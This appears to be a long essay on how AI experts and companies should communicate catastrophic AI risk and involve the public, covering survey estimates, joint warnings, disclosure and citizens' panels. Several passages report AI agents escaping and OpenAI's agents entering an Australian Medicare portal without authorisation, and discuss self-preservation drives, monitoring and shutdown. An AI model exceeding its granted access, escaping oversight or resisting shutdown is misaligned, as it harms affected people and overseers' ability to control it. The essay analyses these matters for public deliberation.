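Safety tests won't protect an accountant's job, and a model that passes them may replace accountants sooner because employers trust it. A campaign that raises fears about jobs to win support for safety tests therefore gives those supporters almost nothing they asked for. To address their concern, it would also have to demand help for workers, such as retraining or income support, or argue for slower development.

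Harm to children fits the policies much better, but rules written for children may do little to prevent catastrophe. OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure that would have required independent audits, which, according to Local News Matters, were to look for risks to children. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't discover whether the same model can break out of its test environment. EPIC argued that the measure was too narrow even for protecting children and would limit families' ability to sue. If so, it would also have failed the families it was meant to help.

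Companies may find such rules easy to accept. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar children's bill before the company co-sponsored the ballot measure. OpenAI (2026) wrote to California's governor in August to support another bill on children and chatbots. The company may have changed its mind or wanted to avoid something stricter. Either way, this is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues feared, that public pressure would produce narrow rules and then fade.

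It hasn't faded yet. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of their claims resemble ones the states had just settled with Meta. Those cases may make AI companies more careful in general, but the strategy's promised move from protecting children to preventing catastrophe has not happened yet.

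### Do worries about AI support one another?

Defenders of the strategy can answer that strengthening one worry about AI tends to strengthen the others. A parent who learns that a company released a chatbot that harmed a child has some reason to doubt that it will be careful with a far more powerful system. On this view, a campaigner can talk about either harm to children or catastrophe without drawing concern away from the other. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support part of this, since headlines about extinction did not make people less worried about immediate harms. But the strategy depends on concern about nearer harms growing into concern about catastrophe. Engagious' script successfully moved from nearer harms to catastrophe, but only by talking about both.

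Concern about one danger from AI can also strengthen concern about another, even when a remedy for the first does nothing about the second. Slower development would help with most of the dangers people fear, but a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing suicide with teenagers helps with only one, and it also makes the product easier to sell. Someone who thinks the chatbot was the whole problem may be satisfied once the company has fixed it. Campaigners who want more have to say so at some point, and it is more honest to do so before asking people for their signatures.

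The other defence is that all campaigns choose what to emphasise. A cancer charity puts one patient on its poster, and nobody expects the poster to rank cancer against heart disease. This is a good defence of a leaflet that is openly campaign material, because readers know that somebody chose its contents to persuade them. It doesn't excuse hiding a sponsor or demanding rules that won't help. It also works less well for experts, whose selective messages can be "sneaky" in Brown's sense. Sending the teacher a leaflet about chatbots would not be an honest reply to her letter, because she had asked about extinction.

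## What do experts owe the public when they disagree or have a stake in AI?

The teacher asked about extinction, so an honest reply has to tell her what experts think about it. Correcting her also requires an expert view to correct her towards. In *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), Hilliard and two colleagues took theirs from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Hilliard and colleagues inferred that the threat is low and named a lack of education about AI as one of the main causes of public fear. This is the deficit model, which works only if there is a settled answer that the public doesn't know. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about eight, and a 3% chance of human extinction is not obviously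 low.

### How far do AI experts agree?

Newer surveys give higher figures, partly because they ask about more than extinction. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. In its latest survey, a year later, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts published these results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the agents escaped, so they can't show how experts reacted to the escape.

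AI Impacts got replies from about one in ten of the researchers it contacted, and those who work at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the survey's questions came from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions got similar answers. One odd phrase therefore probably didn't produce the result, but all four questions asked about outcomes like extinction, and researchers who shared Dietterich's objection may not have taken part.

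Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves. Experts in the other see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 121%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it. A campaigner who quotes the 78% as proof that experts expect a catastrophe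 is misusing it.

Field suggests that sceptical experts may not know the research on AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. This explanation applies the deficit model to AI experts instead of the public, but the evidence for it is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry are more likely to read about safety.

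The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public put the chance at 35%, so correcting the public on this question, as on criminal misuse, would mean making people more worried.

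The panel also considered a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Suppose two forecasters accept both figures and, for simplicity, think progress will be either slow or rapid. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other 80%. Their overall estimates are

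0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

They seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they disagree only about how fast it will improve.

Experts don't agree on what to do either. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents were most hopeful about a future with faster AI development over the next five years, and another 34% about one with slower development. A newer poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 may show a shift. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost four in ten wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, probably describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Nearly half of the 103 still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

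### What does a 10% chance of doom mean?

Individual experts' estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure alongside those of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table also includes the survey medians.

| Source of estimate | Chance | Event | By when | Condition |
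|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | Not stated | None stated |
| Williams (as reported) | 70% | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 10% | Extinction or similar loss of power | Not stated | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 10% | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
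| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 3% | Extinction | 2100 | None stated |

The 10% figure appears three times and means something different each time. Humanity could permanently lose power without anyone dying, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of all people would leave more than seven billion alive.

Even one person's estimate can mislead when it is quoted without its definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, among estimates that run from below 0.01% to 99.9%. In a 2023 blog post, Christiano had given 46% as the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and 20% as the chance that most humans die in that period. By September 2026 he was using words instead of numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful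 risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". This avoids false precision, but one reader will take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 40%.

Journalists can also change an estimate by shortening it. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger accurately in the body. But the summary at the top attributes his figure to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which a hurried reader could take to mean before 2030.

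We can check a weather forecaster's 10% chances of rain by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of those days, but we can't check an estimate of extinction risk that way. Such an estimate expresses how strongly the speaker believes something, and it can rule out other readings of their view. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", so he regards extinction as neither negligible nor inevitable. But according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Reporting his number without that remark makes him sound much better informed than he claims to be.

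Repetition can make a guess look like a finding. A teacher who wanted a second opinion might ask a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a test of 241 models from 33 developers that produced the 10% estimate. But the models learned from text written by people, probably including reports of the same surveys, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

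Experts should explain what they mean by "catastrophic" as carefully as they explain the probability they give. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or if it cost more than $100 billion. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five years of similar losses would pass the financial threshold even if nobody died.

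To report the range fairly, the researcher would tell the teacher who answered, what they were estimating and why they differ. The researcher could write: "In a survey from late 2024, half the AI researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe us out or permanently take away our power. Most of those invited didn't reply. In 2022, skilled forecasters gave much lower figures for extinction alone. I say 1% over ten years, mainly because I expect people to notice serious failures in time to act, and I could be wrong about that." The teacher can then ask whether the escaped agents have changed the researcher's mind. If the researcher gave only the 1% figure, she wouldn't know what reasoning to question. Giving only the full range, 0.01% to 99.9%, would suggest that experts know nothing about the risk.

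### What does signing a joint warning commit an expert to?

Experts who disagree about probabilities can still issue a warning together. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, drew over 50,000 signatures within two months. In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories for their reasons. They wrote to 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21.

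Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Most did not share the letter's focus on existential risk and worried more about misinformation, fraud, job losses or the power of a few companies. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec's paper was a course project without peer review, but even a few such answers show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with all of it.

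Benjamin Rosman, another signatory, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that he agreed with it on average. That is a reasonable standard for a citizen signing a petition, because a petition mainly shows how many people want something. But readers who can't judge the danger themselves also treat a professor's signature as testimony that the text is true. An expert should therefore believe a letter's factual claims and support its main request, or publish any reservations alongside the signature. By that standard, Vardi and Baeza-Yates should not have signed without comment, however good their motives.

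Organisers of public statements can leave signatories less to disagree with by asking them to endorse less, as with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. They could also ask each signatory to explain in a sentence why they signed, and publish the answers. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, signed a letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. Readers would learn a good deal from knowing which of them fear extinction and which fear something else.

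### False reassurance and false alarm

In early 2009 a long series of small tremors frightened the people of L'Aquila, a town in central Italy. On 31 March six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, met there to assess the risk. In a television interview De Bernardinis said the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy, and he agreed that residents could relax over a glass of wine. An earthquake on 6 April killed more than 300 people. Relatives testified that victims who would normally have gone outdoors after a tremor had stayed in bed because of the reassurance.

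A court convicted all seven men of manslaughter in 2012. Two years later, an appeal court cleared the scientists and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence. Nobody can predict earthquakes, as many foreign scientists protested, but De Bernardinis was wrong to give false reassurance. He could honestly have said that a large earthquake was unlikely, because most series of small tremors end harmlessly. His energy argument was false, because an earthquake of magnitude 6.3, like the one that struck, releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, roughly the strongest tremor before the meeting. Residents who knew that the danger remained could have decided for themselves whether to sleep in their cars.

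The officials were partly reacting to a false alarm. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon, had reportedly warned that a large earthquake was about to hit Sulmona, a town about 50 kilometres from L'Aquila. Frightened residents left their homes, but no large earthquake struck. The earthquake in L'Aquila a week later did not vindicate him, because anyone who had fled there from Sulmona would have moved towards the danger.

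Both men claimed to know more than the evidence allowed, and other people suffered for it. An AI expert would repeat De Bernardinis's mistake by telling the teacher that extinction is impossible, and Giuliani's by telling her that her pupils will certainly not grow up. False reassurance about extinction could lead to far more deaths, so Price's principle favours an early warning, but it doesn't justify overstating the danger. People who believe the world will soon end may give up on having children or saving for old age, and they may ignore later warnings if nothing happens.

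A warning can be honest even if the disaster never comes. If the chance of extinction is 10% over ten years and spread evenly, the chance of reaching the fifth year safely is √0.9, or about 95%, so survival until 2031 would not by itself show that Hubinger had raised a false alarm. Williams's estimate of a 70% chance within three years, if nobody regulates AI or slows it down, is easier to test because it leaves only a 30% chance that nothing happens. Experts who make long-range warnings could name smaller events they expect sooner, so that the public can judge the warnings while there is still time to act.

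### Desmond on the ethics of expert communication

In *The ethics of expert communication* (2023), the philosopher Hugh Desmond argues that experts who advise the public should be transparent about the state of the science, including its uncertainties, and should also give people something they can act on. These aims are in tension. Reciting every study would help nobody decide, while an order such as "Leave the building" is easy to act on but conveys no science. Codes of conduct that simply demand transparency therefore leave experts to work out how much to say.

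Desmond's main example is the climate scientist James Hansen, who told the US Congress in 1988 that he was 99% confident that the greenhouse effect was warming the planet. Colleagues objected that climate models did not justify such confidence, but Hansen was relying on simpler evidence, the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from 280 to 350 parts per million and the known physics of how it traps heat. Desmond thinks Hansen was honest in an important sense. Still, Hansen could have been more transparent by adding that many colleagues were less sure, and this would not have made his warning much harder to use. AI experts can usually do the same in a single clause, so transparency often conflicts less with giving a usable warning than it first appears.

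Desmond distinguishes honest framing, which persuades, from dishonest framing, which manipulates. Persuasion helps people make an informed decision about their own goals, whereas manipulation tries to control the decision, for instance by withholding a crucial fact. He asks experts to balance care for people's interests with respect for their ability to choose. If fire breaks out at a crowded concert, organisers may ask everyone to leave and say that there is no time to explain. Falsely claiming that a band member is sick would be manipulative, even if it saved lives. Lack of time is a weak excuse for brevity about AI, because the public has had years to listen and there is no single action that everyone must rush to take.

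Desmond would also allow a physicist who sees a radiation leak but can't measure it to warn neighbours that it is "highly dangerous and potentially cancerous". That seems too permissive, because "It may be highly dangerous, so leave now" is just as urgent and doesn't imply that anyone has measured the leak.

He admits that practical wisdom, the skill of finding the right balance in each case, can seem frustratingly vague, but he denies that any rule could replace it. His account is most useful against experts who think they have done their duty by publishing all the data or declaring their shareholdings. The teacher can learn from a declaration that a speaker might be biased, but not in which direction or by how much.

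### Can the public trust warnings from the companies that build AI?

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later, and on 6 October its handling of the incident was criticised as "not good enough". If OpenAI did not know what its agents had done for part of that time, its monitoring was at fault. Once it knew, it owed the government prompt notice, because only the government could check its own systems and decide what to tell patients. Uncertainty about how serious the incident was would be a poor excuse for waiting, since OpenAI could have explained that uncertainty in an early notice.

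Two days after OpenAI informed Australia, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate AI models. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published by Insider.gr, adds that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had told staff he was open to slowing down. Companies rarely ask to slow the development of their own products, and many people suspected a motive. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. The Los Angeles Times reports another suspicion, that the largest companies want regulation because it would make it harder for new competitors to emerge.

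These motives are plausible, but they don't show that the warnings are false, since a company can profit from saying something true. People who dismiss the danger may have a stake too, because investors and rival companies would lose money if governments slowed AI down. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press while expressing fear in private. If he is right, the companies have falsely reassured the public at least as much as they have exaggerated the danger, and silence would have been worse than the warnings.

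The teacher should give a company's warning less weight if the company would probably have issued it even without a serious danger. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious (odds of 1 to 4). If companies would issue such a warning 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 60% of the time when it isn't, the warning multiplies her odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 and raises her estimate to about 27%. Suppose instead that a company withdraws a profitable product, which it would do 30% of the time if the danger were serious and 3% of the time otherwise. Her odds then rise tenfold, and her estimate goes from 20% to about 71%. The numbers are invented, but they show why she should pay more attention to what a warning costs the company than to how frightening it sounds.

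Amodei's call for a slowdown falls somewhere in between. A slowdown that applied to everyone could suit a company already ahead. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic also promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. That promise is a more convincing sign, because the evaluators might find something embarrassing. Whether it remains convincing depends on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish without permission.

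The reply that insiders know most is also stronger for some claims than for others. Employees know what their systems did in tests, which warnings managers ignored and how often safeguards failed. They have no comparable knowledge of the probability of extinction, which depends on future inventions, governments and rivals. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to take jobs in AI safety, which would make a safety team's alarm weaker evidence than it seems. The public can therefore learn more from an employee's account of a failed safeguard than from the same employee's P(doom).

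For the same reason, a company's duty to disclose is strongest where nobody else can find out. California took a step towards independent checks in September 2026, when its governor signed laws creating a register of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that verify AI systems. An auditor who depends on the company for future work would also have a stake. The teacher can't inspect an AI company herself, so a researcher who answers her letter can help by telling her which claims an outsider has checked and who paid for the checks.

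## How can the public take part in decisions about catastrophic AI risk?

Knowing which claims an outsider has checked would help the teacher decide whom to believe, but it would not address her complaint that nobody asked her. There are several ways to ask the public, which differ in who sets the question and whether anyone has to act on the answer.

In a consultation, the organiser sets the question, people answer it separately, and the organiser can ignore the answers. In a deliberation, people hear evidence and argue with one another before they answer. The organiser usually picks the subject, though participants may choose which problems within it to tackle. Their recommendations are seldom binding. Under shared control, a decision needs the participants' agreement. Sandman, for example, suggested that a company could let a town veto a new factory.

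The table shows how a government might use each form to respond to worries about escaped AI agents.

| Form | What the government does | Who sets the question | Does the answer bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Asks the public online whether companies should report an escape within three days or seven | The government | No |
| Deliberation | Invites 60 people to spend three weekends on the safety of AI agents | The government picks the subject, and the 60 pick the problems | No, though the government may promise a reply |
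| Shared control | Passes a law under which companies may release such agents only on conditions a citizens' panel has accepted | The law, and the panel within it | Yes |

### Finding out what people need to know

Experts can also learn from the public without giving it any part in the decision. Experts using the mental-models method, which Fischhoff helped develop at Carnegie Mellon University, do this to improve their messages. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe the method's five steps in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

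The method starts from a decision that people face. Researchers ask audience members about their goals and options, then ask scientists what they know that is relevant to those goals and options. Suppose voters must decide whether to support a law requiring AI companies to monitor their agents constantly and keep a reliable way to shut them down. The researchers would ask voters what they want to know before deciding, and ask AI scientists how agents escape and what stops them.

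The researchers then draw what the scientists know as an influence diagram. An arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change our prediction of the second. In a simple diagram for this law, arrows would lead from an escape to whether staff notice it in time, and from there to whether anyone can still stop the agent. Suppose scientists put the chance of an escape in a given year at 50%, the chance that staff then notice too late at 10%, and the chance that nobody can then stop the agent at 1%. The chance of losing control that year is

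0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

These figures are invented to show how the diagram can be used. A law that halved the chance of noticing too late would halve the total, so voters need to know how well companies monitor their agents, but they don't need an explanation of how the agents work.

In the third step, researchers interview members of the audience. They base their questions on the diagram but let people answer in their own words. Morgan and Fischhoff say these interviews almost always produce surprises. In their study of radon, people assumed the gas would contaminate a house for years, like toxic waste, though it is easy to deal with. In Kenya, experts wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant, and did not know that shoppers were avoiding the treated meat because they feared the chemical. In interviews about AI, some people might say that an agent would have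 to be conscious to be dangerous. A nurse might point out that nobody could switch off a system that was running half the wards in a hospital.

Comparing the interviews with the diagram can show gaps in both the scientists' and the audience's understanding. The nurse's remark belongs in the scientists' diagram because a shutdown is less likely to work if people depend on the system. The team may also need to recruit someone who understands hospitals. The belief about consciousness shows a gap in the audience's understanding, which the message should address.

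Finally, the researchers draft the message and ask people to think aloud as they read it. If a reader takes "agent" to mean a spy, for example, the researchers know to reword that part. They revise and retest the draft until readers understand it as intended.

The method is much better than the deficit model because it recognizes that experts may have missed something. But it gives the public no power. The researchers choose which decision the message is about, so if a voter objects that nobody asked her whether companies should build such agents at all, the method can only give her clearer information about monitoring them. Officials could change the law after hearing from the nurse, but the method doesn't require them to.

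### What panels on AI have decided

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends working out what they wanted done about AI. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is the final report by the organiser, the EPFL AI Center, a university research centre. Switzerland's statistics office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177, about 2.5% of those invited, offered to attend. The organisers chose the 40 from these volunteers in a lottery weighted to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and political views. The weighting couldn't correct for traits that nobody measured, and people who give up four days to discuss AI are probably unusually interested in it.

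The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament. They then reduced eight groups of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals, by the report's count. These included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

Catastrophic risk was not one of the five issues, although 63% of those who answered the questionnaire were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The participants came closest to it in their general message, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions by itself. The programme may partly explain this, since the report lists the opening lecture's topics as AI's history, how it works, the resources it uses, and Swiss projects, and does not mention loss of control. People may also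 have preferred problems that Switzerland could do something about.

Belgium held a similar panel in 2024, when it chaired the meetings of European Union (EU) governments. Agence Europe (2024) reported that the organisers sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people at random. According to the official report of the Belgian EU Presidency, the panel met over three weekends and had an oversight committee. It produced nine key messages. The first, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), was that AI should help workers without replacing them. The panel also wanted an ambitious strategy for introducing AI across Europe. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes the messages as a general direction rather than specific measures.

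The panel presented its results to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024, four days after EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Press Club Brussels Europe noted that participants were worried about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and that EU policy did not deal with these sufficiently. These complaints came too late to change the Act.

AI companies have also asked the public for advice. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles for an AI model's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, this model was less biased than the company's standard model. The project showed that the public could help write such rules, but Anthropic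 did not ask the public again for the new "constitution" it published for its chatbot Claude in January 2026. A small internal team wrote that document with advice from a few outside experts and from the model itself.

### Did the participants change their minds?

The 39 Swiss participants who completed the exit survey viewed AI more favourably, on average, after four days of discussion. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, cite earlier research in which deliberative polls also made people more optimistic about AI. A deliberative poll surveys a sample of the public before and after they study and discuss a subject.

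Comparing people's views before and after a deliberation can mislead, because views may also change for other reasons, such as the news. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a better design, which includes a control group. In October 2025, 202 Americans discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI, and the researchers compared them with 273 people in the control group. If support for a rule rose by 10 points among participants and 4 in the control group, the best estimate of the effect of deliberation would be 6 points. The law concerned algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, so the poll has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

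A person can also become more hopeful about AI in general without thinking extinction any less likely. The Swiss participants came to view AI more favorably but still asked for an audit body and limits on AI's autonomy. The results could easily differ on another subject, since discussion often makes people more concerned about climate change. An expert who wants to calm the public should not assume that a panel on catastrophic AI risk would do so.

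### Whose values define an existential risk?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at university centres that study human extinction, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that their own field rests on values most people do not share. They gave this as a reason for researchers, as well as governments, to involve the public. A 2024 version sets out the argument in more detail.

"Democratising Risk" calls the most influential set of ideas in existential risk studies the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, which values moving beyond present human biology, with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being, and strong longtermism, which says that the best choice is often the one that does most for the far future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails the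 potential of intelligent life. By this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology.

One of Bostrom's calculations shows how much this can matter. He supposes a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could live in the future, which gives an expected 10⁵² people. If extinction would prevent all those lives, then reducing its probability by only 10⁻²⁰ would be worth

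10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² expected lives,

which is vastly more than the 8 billion people alive today. Someone who accepted this reasoning without limit could justify sacrificing everyone now living for a tiny increase in safety. Cremer and Kemp doubt that a diverse group of ordinary citizens would agree to anything of the kind.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the values are rare is indirect but fairly convincing. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. But nobody has surveyed a representative sample of humanity on all three ideas, and Cremer and Kemp call for more surveys.

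"Democratising Risk", a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, argues that researchers should study how likely a catastrophe is separately from which futures are worth wanting, and should state their moral assumptions openly. It proposes that citizens' assemblies review the policies that existential risk researchers recommend, and that the policies then go to a wider group of citizens for approval. It argues that those who bear a risk should decide whether to take it, that diverse groups judge hard questions better, and that voters can block extreme measures, such as the constant surveillance of everyone that Nick Bostrom suggests might be needed to control some technologies.

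One reply to Cremer and Kemp is that scholars only explore ideas and do not make decisions. Cremer and Kemp answer that these scholars advise governments and that a UN report has adopted the term "existential risk". In a subtler reply, the philosopher Toby Ord leaves "humanity's potential" undefined and suggests that we first make ourselves safe and then reflect together on what we want. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't tell what threatens our potential until we have some idea of what it is.

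They concede, however, that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction, which limits how far their argument applies to AI. The researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% expects 80 million deaths counting only people now alive, a figure that doesn't depend on transhumanism or longtermism. The critique does apply to what should be done about the risk, because longtermists can disagree with other people about how many present lives a delay is worth, or whether never building superintelligence would itself be a disaster.

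The claim that a diverse panel makes better judgements depends on its members also having diverse evidence. If 40 people make independent errors of similar size, their errors partly cancel out, and the error in their average is typically about √40, or roughly six, times smaller than one person's. But if all 40 learned about AI from the same lecturer, averaging won't remove any mistakes in the lecture.

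### When there is no time to ask

An AI incident can develop within days, but the Swiss organisers published their report three months after the assembly met. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) accepts that a panel can't diagnose a technical failure or choose an emergency response. But the panel can set limits on emergency action beforehand and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them.

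A panel might decide, for example, that the government may order a company to switch off a model for 14 days after an escape, as long as the government publishes its reasons. Parliament would have to turn this into law, and a new panel could review each use of the power. The time limit matters because governments have often used emergencies to take powers and then kept them. This arrangement handles the problem of speed well because officials can act within hours, within limits the public has already set.

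Landemore proposes a process for broader questions, such as what AI should never be allowed to do. AI chatbots would first interview a large share of humanity and produce a draft within months. People would then improve the draft in online discussions, and citizens' assemblies around the world could later amend or replace it. She admits that chatbot users are not representative of humanity, and that AI models often show more extreme values than the average person in international surveys. AI companies would also control the tool that summarised what people thought of them. The draft would help identify topics for discussion, but it would be weak evidence of what humanity wants.

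### Steering and secrets

Whoever organises a panel can influence its conclusions. In Switzerland, a professor from the organising centre gave the opening lecture, and the participants later recommended secure funding for AI research, naming the centre's university as an example. Participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and people in the region already trusted universities more than any other organisation to develop AI responsibly, so the recommendation doesn't prove bias. But the rating is limited evidence of neutrality, because people who have heard only one side may not notice what is missing.

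The organiser's aims can be a problem even when a public panel is given fair evidence. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, wants public anxiety to shape how AI develops, and expects this to "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Rose works at IBM, which sells AI, though he writes in a personal capacity. If a company judges a panel by whether people use more AI afterwards, it is using engagement to correct public concern.

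*Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that groups tend to move towards the positions that members support during discussion, especially when the members justify them well. The novelty of an argument doesn't have this effect. This suggests that participants respond to reasons, though the finding is a correlation, so the reasons may not have caused the change. It also means that an organiser can steer a panel by inviting skilled speakers for only one side.

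The best safeguard is to have people who disagree about the danger choose the speakers together, to publish all the material, and to let participants call their own witnesses. Organisers could also run two panels, one hearing mainly from sceptics and the other mainly from worried experts. If both panels ask for the same rule, the choice of speakers probably did not produce the result.

Some evidence would be dangerous to share with either panel, such as how to make a virus with AI's help or how an agent got past a company's defences. Xiyue suggests giving panels questions that don't require such details. People can decide how much risk to accept from engineered viruses without knowing how to make them, just as they can decide how far homes should be from a chemical plant without knowing how to blow it up.

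This reply is mostly right, but it gives companies and governments an excuse to hide embarrassing facts. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States used the threat of nuclear war to justify secrecy that weakened democratic control of the military. An independent inspector with access to everything could tell the panel what kind of information was missing and whether it would make the danger look larger or smaller. The panel would still have to trust the inspector, so its members should have a say in who is chosen.

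### Will anyone act on the answer?

Most panels can only advise. The Swiss report calls the 20 proposals a "working basis" for further reflection and does not say that anyone has agreed to carry them out. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public input, says the programme fell far short of what the company could have supported. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes warnings that online participation can produce plenty of activity but no real influence unless institutions commit to it. People who give up two weekends to take part and then hear nothing would have good reason to be angrier than before.

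*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a representative panel of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would receive three months of training and serve for two years. The panel would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. AI companies could ignore the panel's choice, but they would then lose access to federal contracts that required them to follow it.

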